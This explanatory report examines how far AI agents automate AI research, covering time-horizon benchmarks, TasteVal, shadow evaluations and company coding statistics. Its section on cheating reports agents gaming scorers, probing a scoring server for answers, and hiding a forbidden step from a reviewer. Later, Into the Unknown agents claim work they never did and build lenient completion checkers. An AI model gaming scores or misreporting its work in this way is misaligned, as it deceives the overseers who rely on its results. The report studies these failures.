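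People chose the problem, built the scoring system, and gave each agent a different, deliberately vague direction to explore. Without those directions, the agents soon converged on a few approaches and made slower progress. The experiment is good evidence that agents can invent and test methods once somebody has set a measurable goal, but it provides little evidence about whether they can choose the goal.

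The score of 0.97 should also be read with caution, because the agents could submit predictions to the scoring server as often as they liked, though they didn't have the correct answers. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this effectively turned the final test into a practice test. On new datasets, which gave a better check, the best method achieved a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, which was still twice the human baseline, according to Import AI (2026). Another method worked on mathematics but failed on coding because it relied on the strong model's untrained guesses, which were much worse for code.

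The label-correction method had worked well on a four-billion-parameter model, but when Anthropic then tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production training system, the score rose by only half a point, which was within the noise. The production model's preferences between replies were too weak to correct many labels. Wen and colleagues suspect that they elicited these preferences poorly, since they tried only one simple way of asking.

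A later Anthropic project had more success with transfer. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner set agents to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and flattery. The best methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger than those the agents had used. Anthropic reports that agents also improved an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 almost to the level of the released model on the chosen safety tests. Failure to transfer is therefore common but not inevitable, and the only way to find out whether a method transfers is to test it at the larger scale, which costs more.

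### Cheating and false progress

Reward hacking means getting a high score by exploiting the scoring method instead of doing the intended task. The agents in the weak-teacher experiment did this in several ways that none of the researchers had predicted.

- In mathematics, they noticed that the most common answer to a problem was often correct, so they could do well without learning from the teacher.
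- In coding, they wrote tests and ran the programs they were supposed to judge by other means.
- They trained models with many random seeds, picked the luckiest and used it to train the next generation.
- They extracted correct answers from the scoring server. An agent changed its prediction for one example, left the rest alone and checked whether the score went up or down. It did this for the five examples it was least sure about.

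Patches didn't stop the cheating, because the agents found new tricks. Limiting submissions helped only when the agents were allowed around ten over hundreds of hours. Under looser limits, they budgeted their submissions and cheated anyway.

These examples have a common cause. The more attempts an agent makes against one scorer, the more chances it has to find the scorer's mistakes, and the keep-or-discard rule preserves whatever exploits them. Running more experiments therefore helps only if the scorer is good enough. Tasks with no objective score are especially vulnerable to this problem. Tang's method, for example, uses the same model to produce the work and to judge it, so the model may miss its own mistakes.

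卡皮巴拉在硅谷 considers hidden tests and private scores more effective than telling an agent not to cheat, and AIDE² provides some evidence that they help. Srikanth and colleagues asked its agents to speed up kernels, the low-level routines that run on graphics chips. The agents saw only how fast each routine ran in isolation. The researchers then put the routines into real training programs and checked how much of the speedup remained. By this measure, the starting agent cheated in 55% of cases and the final agent in 32%, compared with 39% for Weco's production agent. AIDE² had never selected for honesty on this task. But the final agent's rate is still high, and the researchers couldn't identify which rewrites had reduced it.

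In Anthropic's later project, one agent reviewed every proposed method before it ran, and a model checked the records afterwards. Anthropic (2026) found cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 research runs and excluded them. Some agents resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to score higher by chance, some built training data to imitate the benchmark, and some hid a forbidden step from the reviewer. The true rate may be higher, because the check relied on agents revealing their intentions in their written reasoning.

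Honest agents can also accumulate bad changes. A change may be kept because of a lucky score, or it may help at first but do harm once other parts of the program change. Prime Intellect, an AI company that ran agents in a contest to train a small model in fewer steps, later tried removing the agents' changes one at a time. Together with some retuning, this improved the record by about 20 steps, because several of the changes had been making things worse. The final AIDE² agent contained a rule meant to guard against lucky scores, but when the researchers replayed the test runs, they found that the rule had never altered a choice.

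### Why a better agent may not be a better improver

AIDE² improved a research agent seven times, but the same production agent wrote every new version. Each improvement gave the production agent a better program to edit but did not make it better at editing. For the improvements to compound, the improved research agent would have to take over the rewriting and do it better than the production agent did.

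The two jobs require different skills. In the inner loop, an agent edits a program and gets a score fairly quickly. In the outer loop, it has to work out from long records why another agent performed badly, and each attempt requires a full round of tests. The outer loop's score is also noisier, because luck affects both the research agent's search and the scoring of its solutions. An agent could easily get better at writing weather-forecasting code without getting better at diagnosing other agents. The Darwin Gödel Machine relies on a similar assumption, that an agent's skill at repairing software indicates its skill at rewriting itself.

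Srikanth and colleagues tested this directly in what they call an ignition test. They put the best agent from the first half of the AIDE² run in charge of the outer loop and compared it with the production agent in the same role. Both started with the same research agent to improve, and each had three runs of 50 steps.

The average final grades were almost identical, at 0.780 for the improved agent and 0.782 for the production agent. The improved agent got close to its final level after about 20 steps, while the production agent took about 40. That difference would be important if it held up, but three runs of each agent are too few to tell, and the researchers call the result inconclusive. They decided that running enough trials for a firm answer would be too expensive.

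Both averages also ended close to the 0.778 that the original run had reached. This may be a coincidence, or it may mean that rewriting the harness could improve the results little further while the model inside it stayed the same. If so, even a much better improver would soon have needed a better model in the harness to make more progress.

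## What tests show about AI's skill at research

A research agent's success depends largely on the model it uses, and models do much better on some tests of research skill than on others. The best models are far faster than skilled people at improving a program that can be scored exactly. But when agents tried to answer open research questions and write papers about them, experts rejected the papers outright. Much of the difference comes from how much people decide before the agent starts, including the question, the measure of success and the standard the answer has to meet.

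### Speeding up code

Anthropic runs the same test whenever it releases a model. Claude receives code that trains a small AI model and has to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster.

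The size of the speedup depends on how inefficient the starting code is, so Anthropic warns against reading it as a gain in real training. The comparison between models is more informative because they all faced the same task. The comparison with humans is weaker because Anthropic says how long a person takes to reach a speedup of 4, but not how far the same person would get in a week. Mythos Preview is far ahead of what an expert can do in a working day, but experts might do much better with more time.

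Models have also become good at reproducing published research. In CORE-Bench, another benchmark with a clear right answer, the model gets a paper's code and data and has to rerun the analysis and get the same results. Success rates rose from roughly 20% in 2024 to near the maximum 15 months later.

### How long a task a model can finish

Speedups and success rates on different benchmarks are hard to compare. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, proposed human working time as a common scale in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025). A model's 50% time horizon is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes about half the time.

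According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the organisation hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt most of the tasks. The length of a task is the geometric mean of their successful times. An agent then attempts each task six times, and reviewers check suspicious runs for reward hacking. Finally, METR fits a logistic curve, which can be written as

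p(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)ᵏ)

Here *p* is the agent's chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t*, and *k* determines how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. The horizon *h* is the task length at which *p* is one half. METR also calculates the length at which *p* is 0.8, which is always shorter.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take a person, and agents usually finish them several times faster. The 50% success rate at that length is an average across tasks, and a model's reliability varies from one task to another. GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always completed about a third of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The people in the comparison are new to each task, as a new hire or freelancer would be. Someone who already knew the project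 would probably need less time.

Anthropic cites time horizons of about four minutes for Claude Opus 3 in March 2024 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 two years later. Horizons used to double about every seven months and now double about every four.

By then METR was running out of hard tasks. Cotra (2026) warned in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* against taking the 12-hour figure literally, because its 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR, where she works, had few very long tasks, and for many of those it had guessed how long humans would take instead of measuring it. A model's limit is also hard to estimate when it solves nearly every task. In May 2026, METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks.

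*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the measurements in November with much longer tasks. Citing The Information, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. Longer tasks help for a while, but they are harder to calibrate. METR would have to pay several experts for weeks each to time a task that lasts several weeks, and some of them would fail the task.

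The trend is more reliable than the individual time horizons. When METR (2026) moved to a larger set of tasks in January, its new estimates for 14 models generally stayed within the old margins of error. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for errors in the human times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But if the human times are all too high or all too low by the typical difference between two people, every horizon is off by a factor of 2.3. Counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, because the times from successful attempts understate the difficulty of tasks that some experts fail. ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether METR had used more skilled people for the harder tasks, which could also change the doubling time.

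Time horizons also depend on the kind of task. *WeirdML Time Horizons* applies the same idea to a benchmark of unusual machine learning problems and finds a doubling time of about five months, close to METR's. But its horizon for Claude Opus 4.6 is about 38 hours, three times METR's estimate for the same model.

Doubling the time a task takes people also doesn't always add the same difficulty for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Tasks that take people between two and 30 minutes hardly became more difficult for AI as they got longer. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. This means some of the early growth in time horizons required relatively little improvement in AI.

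Most of METR's original tasks are self-contained, clearly specified and automatically scored. Real work is often messier, and Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that time horizons are many times shorter on work inside OpenAI and Google than on METR's tasks.

### Choosing experiments

Research judgement is difficult to test on its own, since a model that codes quickly can look like a good researcher by running more experiments. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) separates the two skills. The model under test designs experiments and interprets the results, while a second model, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes and runs the code. The eight tasks cover subjects such as choosing training data and modelling human preferences. The researcher, whether human or AI, has 40 hours of computing per task on a single H100, a powerful graphics chip. After each experiment the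 researcher sees a practice score, but the final score comes from data the researcher has never seen.

Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. They first paid the experts to spend 4 to 16 hours reading about the field. At least two experts then attempted each task with the same chip, time limit and coding model, but without AI help in designing experiments. The best human attempt at each task became the standard for comparison:

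compute multiplier = chip hours the expert needs / chip hours the model needs

Both numbers refer to reaching the same score. Two runs rarely end with equal scores, so the comparison uses the worse run's final score. If a model passes the expert's final score after 20 hours, and the expert needed all 40 to reach it, the multiplier is 2.

Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. The interval is wide because there are only eight tasks and the multipliers often differ greatly between them. Jaffe and Sherburn trust the trend more than any single model's number. The multiplier doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled about every three months since. Claude Opus 5.5's runs cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert's.

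A multiplier of 2.3 can come from results that are only slightly better, because a small lead can save many hours of computing if scores rise slowly late in a run. The models' final scores, measured relative to the expert's, have doubled every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration. Progress has therefore accelerated mainly in how quickly recent models reach a good result, and much less in how good their final result is.

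The models also reached these results without new ideas. Jaffe and Sherburn had a model classify 540 submissions by novelty, and none contained a component that was new to the literature. A search of about 1,600 further experiments from the best runs found none either. But the human submissions also contained none, and 92% of them only tuned or combined known methods. A short project with a clear score probably gives people and models little reason to invent anything, so TasteVal can't show which is more inventive.

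The experts were better at deciding which results to trust. In their strongest attempts, they first measured how much the score varied between identical runs, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed.

TasteVal's biggest limitation is that people supply both the problem and the practice score, while researchers at AI companies often have to find their own measure of progress. To see how much the score mattered, Jaffe and Sherburn hid it from the models on four tasks. The multiplier of Claude Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and that of the older Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 0.14 to 0.057. With only four tasks, neither drop is statistically significant. The comparison also puts the models at a disadvantage, because the experts could see their scores.

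### Choosing the next step

Anthropic tested how well Claude models choose the next step in research. It used real sessions in which its researchers worked with Claude on open-ended problems, such as finding out why a training run kept crashing, and identified 129 moments when the researcher had taken an unproductive detour. Various Claude models read the session up to that moment and proposed a next step. Another Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether the proposal or the researcher's choice was better. Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, won 51% of the time, and Claude Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026.

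People were bound to do badly on moments that Anthropic had selected because the researcher went wrong. Anthropic also ran the test on 127 moments when the researcher's next move had been strong, and the models won only about 20% of the time. This is some evidence that the judge didn't simply favour Claude's proposals. But neither set provides a fair comparison, because Anthropic chose one for researchers' weak moves and the other for their strong ones.

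As a rough calculation, suppose that a fraction *q* of all decisions resemble the first set and the rest resemble the second. A model would then win 0.64*q* + 0.20(1 − *q*) of the time, which exceeds one half only if *q* is above 0.68. The model would therefore be the better guide overall only if researchers went wrong at more than two thirds of decisions, and nobody has measured how often they do.

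The rise from 51% to 64% is better evidence because the models were tested on the same moments. But there were only 129 moments, so each percentage has a standard error of about four points.

METR's November update also included tasks that need judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review report, describes two of them. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. The first task is much closer to AI research, which includes designing new evaluations.

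### Answering open questions

To test AI on whole research projects, some developers have sent AI-written papers to conferences. One of three papers from a later version of Sakana AI's AI Scientist scored above the acceptance threshold at a 2025 workshop. But peer review is a noisy test. NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, has twice had separate committees review the same papers, and the results suggest that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if reviewed again. A developer can also submit many papers and publicise only the successes.

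*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) introduces an alternative called a shadow evaluation. An agent works on the central question of a good unpublished paper, and its authors grade the result. The agent can't look up the answer, and the graders have already spent months on the question. AI as Normal Technology used these case studies in its argument about Amdahl's law.

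The researchers chose two papers submitted to NeurIPS in 2026. One was about controlling the personas that language models adopt. The other was about detecting when a model that analyses tables receives data unlike the data it was built for. Claude Opus 4.8 had six days for each question, including a one-day extension, along with $3,000 in credits for using the model, extra computing for experiments and full web access.

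The authors gave the agent's papers a 2 and a 1 on a scale from 1 to 6, both clear rejections. Before the experiment, 12 collaborators had estimated the chance of a weak acceptance or better, and their median estimate was 30%.

The agents handled the engineering well. They read the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. This surprised the collaborators, most of whom had expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't fix. The graders also thought that the agents' first ideas resembled their own early approaches. The trouble came when the agents had to decide what to do with those ideas:

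- The agent working on personas planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on one method after five. Both agents gave up their most ambitious ideas within ten hours, after weak tests on small datasets.
- The agents asked AI reviewers for criticism, and their own reviewing tool never once recommended acceptance. They responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, without rethinking the experiments.
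- Neither spent half of its credits, even though its paper still fell short of its own standard.
- Both papers were longer than the conference allowed.

The agents did no significant reward hacking. They dropped attractive claims when the evidence went against them, so their problem was poor judgement about what to try next rather than dishonesty. GPT-5.6 Sol failed in nearly all the same ways when it repeated one of the projects in OpenAI's own coding harness.

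Two papers are a very small sample. The graders knew that an AI had written them and might have preferred their own approach to the question, but the scores were so low that any bias probably didn't change the verdict. More importantly, no human expert attempted the same questions in six days. The original authors had taken months, and a person with six days might also have produced a paper that NeurIPS would reject.

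*Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) covers more problems. The researchers asked ten scientists, nearly all with ties to American national laboratories, to propose follow-up studies that nobody had yet published. The resulting 15 problems come mostly from physics, chemistry, materials science and quantum computing, with a few from machine learning for science. For each problem, the scientist set out what a successful paper would have to establish. Nine agents attempted all 15 with no time limit, and the researchers could restart an agent up to five times if its work was unfinished.

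None of the 135 papers met all of the scientist's conditions for success, and 114 failed an integrity check. Ninety papers didn't match their own code, 85 reported numbers that contradicted the records, and 68 claimed work that the agent hadn't done. GPT-6 Astra did best, with 11 of its 15 papers passing the integrity check.

Some of the false claims do not look deliberate. Claude Fable 5 planned a set of experiments but left four of them out of the program that launched the runs. It then built its completion checker from the same incomplete list. The checker reported that all 41 runs had finished, and the agent kept relying on it. The researchers inspected the records of 64 papers and found this kind of lenient checking in 58. In 34, the agent noticed that it had missed a requirement but wrote up the shortfall instead of trying another approach.

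The score of zero partly reflects very strict grading. GPT-6 Astra met about 84% of the conditions specific to each problem. If a paper had to meet 20 such conditions and had an independent 84% chance of meeting each one, it would meet them all only about 3% of the time. Some conditions concern paperwork, and 128 papers had inadequate files or records. The problems are open, so some of the scientific targets may be impossible to reach, and no human team attempted them for comparison. The judge was another copy of GPT-6 Astra, the model that ranked first. The false claims are more worrying than the zero, because an agent can report honestly even when its method fails.

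### Why these results are compatible

| Test | What people supply | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's speed test | The program, the goal and an exact score | A faster program |
| METR's original time horizons | A self-contained task | Passing an automatic check |
| TasteVal, by Jaffe and Sherburn | A problem and a practice score | Matching the best expert with less computing |
| Shadow evaluations, by Kirgis and colleagues | A research question | A paper fit for a leading conference |
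| *Into the Unknown*, by Lee and colleagues | A direction and a list of conditions | Meeting every condition |

The same weakness does more harm when people supply less feedback. Claude Fable 5.1 often failed to check whether an improvement was only noise, but in TasteVal it kept receiving scores that could correct a mistaken belief. In the shadow evaluations, an agent that rejected a good idea after one weak test received no such scores, and could then spend days running competent experiments on a worse idea.

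The tests also use different human standards. TasteVal compares a model with an expert who has 40 hours of computing and a problem small enough for one chip. The shadow evaluations compare an agent's paper with the standard of work that took experts months. A model could therefore beat the expert in TasteVal and still fall short in the shadow evaluations.

Some of the contrast is due to comparing older models with newer ones. Claude Opus 4.8, which wrote the rejected papers, had a TasteVal multiplier of 0.84, so it was slightly below the best experts even with a score to guide it. Newer models might do better in a shadow evaluation, but the difference between models can't explain all of the contrast. Claude Opus 5.5 beat the experts on TasteVal, yet in *Into the Unknown* only four of its 15 papers passed the integrity check, and none was valid.

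### Will training close the gap in judgement?

TasteVal provides the best support for Anthropic's suggestion that models may acquire research judgement in time. The multiplier rose about 85-fold between GPT-4 in 2023 and Claude Opus 5.5, and Jaffe and Sherburn think companies may not yet be training for this skill directly. More thinking may also help. When the researchers made Claude Opus 5.0 keep reasoning between experiments, it began writing down predictions and rules for stopping a failing run. Its efficiency rose by an estimated 38%, although the confidence interval includes zero.

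The main argument for a lasting gap is that judgement is hard to train because research ideas are hard to score. Epoch AI finds that measured AI capabilities have sped up mostly in programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answer, and cautions that other skills may not have sped up as much. Jaffe and Sherburn add that models have so far improved on their test by tuning and adapting known methods, so progress could slow once it requires new ideas. Anthropic accepts that more data and compute might not give AI the judgement of a great researcher, in which case AI would need a new idea comparable to the transformer.

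The disagreement depends largely on whether judgement learned on scored problems carries over to unscored ones. TasteVal's hidden-score experiment gives a little evidence that it does. Claude Opus 5.0 was 8 times as efficient as Claude Opus 4.5 with the score visible and about 9 times as efficient with it hidden, although both models did worse when it was hidden. The experiment covered only four tasks, and people had still chosen the problems.

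AI reviewers might eventually provide a score for open-ended work. In the shadow evaluations, they found many of the flaws that the human experts later criticised, and Kirgis and colleagues suggest that a reliable reviewer could drive quick progress through reinforcement learning. But both papers deserved rejection, so the experiment doesn't show whether the AI reviewers can recognise good work or would reject everything. One outside tool recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents relied too heavily on its advice. Training a model against a reviewer like that would probably teach it to produce papers the reviewer accepts, even if the research is poor.

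The open-ended tests show a large gap in 2026, but they can't show that it will last. *Into the Unknown* reports improvement from Claude Opus 5 to Claude Opus 5.5, with the share of integrity conditions met rising from about 60% to 90% and the share of problem-specific conditions met rising from 67% to 80%. This is evidence that the later model executes better and reports more honestly on problems that scientists chose. None of these tests tracks whether successive models are getting better at choosing worthwhile problems themselves, which is the part of research judgement that matters most for working without people.

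Kirgis and colleagues report that their collaborators disagree about what went wrong in the shadow evaluations, variously blaming a lack of creativity, poor judgement and a tendency to become locked into an early idea. The remedy may depend on the cause. A harness that forces an agent to keep several approaches alive might prevent lock-in, but it wouldn't help an agent that has no better approach to try.

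## How the researcher's job is changing inside AI companies

Inside AI companies, people supply the judgement that agents lacked in the open-ended tests. A researcher chooses a question, leaves most of the coding to agents and steps in when they go wrong. Until 2023, according to Anthropic, its staff wrote code and documents on laptops, much like people at any other technology company. They then began asking chatbots for short pieces of code and pasting them into a text editor. From 2025, agents could write and edit whole files, and by mid-2026 they could run code and hand hours of work to other agents. One employee said it had been about five months "since I last wrote any code myself".

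Debugging has changed in the same way. When a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of Anthropic's training jobs, an engineer gave Claude a little text about the problem and access to the computing cluster. Claude tried one setting at a time until it found the obscure debugging option that triggered the crash, then reproduced the fault and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours instead of the usual two or three days.

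### What the companies have counted

In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its shared codebase. The share had been in the low single digits before the company launched its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025. Anthropic's engineers also each merged about eight times as much code in the second quarter of 2026 as in the baseline period, which Anthropic gives as 2021–2025 in one passage and 2024 in another. The choice of baseline probably makes little difference, because output per engineer was flat until 2025.

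Even with Claude's share at 80%, engineers could be writing more code by hand than before. Total output is eight times what it was, so the remaining 20% is 1.6 times the old total. But some of that 20% is code that other software generates automatically, and some is Claude's work that the company's tracking misses.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August the company's median researcher was using more than $600 of computing a day to run agents, at the prices outside customers pay. A researcher at the 90th percentile was using more than $7,000. OpenAI counts everyone in its research organisation as a researcher, including managers and infrastructure staff. The organisation as a whole logged 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, whereas before June agents had run for less time than people worked. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* converts this to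 24.8 hours of agent running time per eight-hour human day, spread over many agents working at once. The ratio measures time, so it doesn't mean that agents did three times as much research as people.

OpenAI sorted the agents' output into the six phases of Epoch AI's task list. Research and infrastructure code was the largest category in January. By August every category had grown, with notable increases in technical help and in monitoring training runs, but high-level planning was still a minimal share. Planning would look small by this measure even if agents did a lot of it, because a plan takes far fewer words than the code that carries it out. But OpenAI also says that people still set the priorities.

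At OpenAI, someone had to intervene at least once in more than half of the agents' successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Anthropic reports that Claude succeeded without correction on 76% of its most open-ended tasks in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. The companies' figures are hard to compare because the tasks differ, Anthropic uses another Claude to judge success, and OpenAI's figure covers six months during which its agents were improving.

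AI writes 75% of new code across Google, up from 25% in October 2024, and human developers review it, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI*. Google's October 2026 safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon*, finds that some components of AI research are becoming automated, but that "humans remain involved" and AI has not significantly accelerated the research from end to end. The share of code that AI writes is therefore a poor guide to how much of the research it has automated.

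### Why more code is not the same as more research

Anthropic calls its eightfold increase "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity, because lines of code measure quantity. In July 2026, Thomas Kwa of METR tried to work out what the increase implies for researcher uplift, meaning how many times more a researcher produces with AI tools than without them. His simplest model treats research output as a product of code and everything else a researcher does:

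*Y* = *C*^β × *O*^(1 − β)

*C* is the amount of code, *O* is the amount of other work, and β is the share of time that researchers spent on coding before AI. If code rises by a factor *M* and other work stays the same, output rises by a factor of *M*^β. Kwa assumes that coding took half the time, so eight times as much code multiplies output by √8, or about 2.8. The result depends heavily on that assumption, and would be about 1.9 if coding had taken 30% of the time and 4.3 if it had taken 70%.

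The calculation also counts every line as equally useful. In a METR trial from early 2025, developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines for a task when they could use AI. Correcting for the middle of that range would bring Kwa's estimate down to around 2. People also use AI to write code they would never have bothered to write by hand. Someone at METR might chart how a project's tasks depend on one another, or redo all of its statistics for a single sanity check. On the other hand, the calculation leaves out any help AI gives beyond coding, which would make the estimate too low. Kwa settles on about 2.5, but says this is his own opinion and that others at METR disagree.

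In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 people on its research teams how much they produced with Claude Mythos Preview compared with having no AI, on projects they would have worked on anyway. The median answer was about four times as much. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.

A larger survey by METR suggests one reason these answers are high. Between February and April 2026, METR questioned 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers and academics. It distinguished speed, meaning how much faster a person gets through a set of tasks, from value, meaning how much more the person's work is worth to the team. A researcher might use AI to build an interactive dashboard in an hour instead of a week, but that adds little value if the project didn't need a dashboard. The median respondent reported working 3 times as fast but creating only 1.4 to 2 times as much value,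 depending on how METR worded the question. METR suspects that Anthropic's respondents may have included work they took on only because AI made it easy.

Even the value figures may be too high. In METR's early-2025 trial, developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. Tools have improved greatly since then, so the slowdown is out of date, but people may still misjudge their own speed. METR's own staff, who know about that result, reported the smallest gains in value of any group. METR also examined seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. It could check the public work of two of them and concluded that both had overstated the gain. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part, so the sample may not be representative.

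Company records avoid some of these problems. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer had ordered them to use AI to double their output, measured in pull requests (proposed changes to shared code). Between early 2025 and April 2026, monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 to 44.3.

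He and his colleagues attribute only part of that rise to developers' use of AI. They compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI, and subtracted the change among developers whose use of AI had stayed the same. Their main estimate is that using AI multiplied output by 1.46. This could be too low, because the method leaves out anything that reached the whole company at once, such as automated code review. The heaviest users roughly tripled their output and light users gained nothing, though this may be because productive people use AI more.

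The developers don't seem to have gamed the target by splitting their work into smaller pull requests. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, and extra working days explain at most a fifth of the increase. But He and colleagues acknowledge that none of their checks measures the value of the added code. Their company had also made the count a target, which is common. TechSpot's *Google says AI now generates 75% of its new code* describes internal documents in which Meta aimed for agents to assist with 55% of code changes in some groups. Anthropic says it doesn't reward people for lines of code.

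The software company is also an imperfect guide to AI companies, because its developers used much less AI. By April 2026, they were spending an average of $856 a month each on Claude Code. OpenAI's median researcher would spend that much on AI in less than a day and a half.

### Amdahl's law

Amdahl's law gives the overall speedup when AI speeds up only part of the work. Suppose a project takes 100 hours, and AI speeds up 80 hours of that work tenfold. Those 80 hours shrink to 8 and the other 20 stay the same, so the project takes 28 hours, which is about 3.6 times faster. Even if the 80 hours shrank to nothing, the project would still take 20 hours, so it could never be more than 5 times faster.

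The general formula given earlier comes from the same calculation. When AI makes a fraction *p* of the work *s* times faster, the project takes (1 − *p*) + *p*/*s* of its original time. However large *s* becomes, the project's overall speedup stays below 1 / (1 − *p*).

| What happens to the 100-hour project | Sped-up work | Other work | Total | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI does 80 hours of it ten times faster | 8 hours | 20 hours | 28 hours | 3.6 |
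| AI does those 80 hours instantly | 0 hours | 20 hours | 20 hours | 5 |
| As in the first row, but the other work takes half as long again | 8 hours | 30 hours | 38 hours | 2.6 |
| As in the first row, but the other work takes half as long | 8 hours | 10 hours | 18 hours | 5.6 |

In the first row, the other work grows from 20% of the project to 71%. So a researcher's day can change almost completely while the whole project speeds up much less.

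Amdahl's law assumes that people keep doing the same mix of work. If a researcher spent half their time coding and only coding got faster, they could at most double their output, including code. Anthropic's engineers merge eight times as much code, so either they also got much faster at other work or the mix has changed. Kwa's model allows the mix to change, so it can produce an uplift above 2.

Some of the additional work is clearly useful. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that the same work would have taken a person four years. But Anthropic gives this as an example of work that wouldn't otherwise have happened, so the benefit is the reduction in errors rather than four years of saved labor.

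### Code review becomes the bottleneck

Anthropic has already run into the limit that Amdahl's law describes. Its staff produce so much code that human review, in which a second person reads a change before it goes in, has become a bottleneck. Faster coding can leave reviewers with more to read, which is the danger in the third row of the table.

The software company in He and colleagues' study had the same problem. Pull requests rose 3.1-fold, but the number of people reviewing them rose only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The company coped mostly by automating reviews. AI reviewed about 19% of pull requests before the change and 84% afterwards, while the share reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%. The share with a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%, while the share approved without comment stayed at around half.

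The company didn't have to undo a larger share of changes, which is mildly reassuring. But developers usually undo a change because someone has noticed a problem, and problems may go unnoticed for longer in code that nobody has read closely. Less careful review could also explain why the company kept accepting most of the changes.

At Anthropic, an automated reviewer now reads every proposed code change. The company tested it on old code and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. People had missed all of those bugs, but the test didn't measure how many bugs people catch that the tool would miss, which matters more if it is to replace human reviewers. Der Spiegel (2026) reported that Anthropic's developers still have to check AI-written code line by line because too much of it doesn't work.

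Other companies have gone further. The software company StrongDM instructs that code from its own agents "must not be reviewed by humans". *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) describes a dispute between people who see human review as the obstacle to faster development and people who want a responsible human at every step. Skipping review is attractive because, once AI has sped up the coding, the only way past the fivefold limit is to speed up the other work too, as the fourth row of the table shows.

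Reviewing research is harder than reviewing code, because a program can pass its tests and still answer the wrong question. An agent may also report an experiment it never ran, as Lee and colleagues found in tests. Anthropic says its staff now have far more ideas, tools and simulations than they can follow up. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), which draws on conversations with ten of the company's researchers and engineers, predicts the same problem across science and calls validation the new bottleneck.

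### What is left to people

People still choose the goals. Anthropic says that its engineers can give Claude a vaguely specified problem and let it choose the method, but that Claude's judgement about which goals to pursue still has large gaps. People also decide which results to trust and when to give up on an approach. At OpenAI, they decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system, as they did when the company paused some of its training in the summer of 2026.

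The rest of the job is supervision, which isn't always satisfying. One Anthropic employee described days when everything works and "nothing I do matters", and others when everything breaks and the employee realizes how little they had understood of the work. The second kind of day is more worrying, because a supervisor who has lost track of a project can't judge its results.

Agents have taken over much of the work beginners used to do. Early in their careers, Anthropic's employees typically carry out tasks that someone else has specified, such as fixing a broken export button. Later they receive a goal and work out how to reach it, and the most senior people decide what their team should build next. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had an automated "research intern", a system that, like a human intern, carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some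 that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

This doesn't necessarily make junior staff less productive. In He and colleagues' study, using AI raised output by 27% among the most junior engineers and 42% among senior ones, but the difference between the two groups could be due to chance. Managers gained the most, at about 86%, perhaps because many had previously written little code. The study didn't look at hiring, and a company whose junior engineers became more productive could still decide it needs fewer of them.

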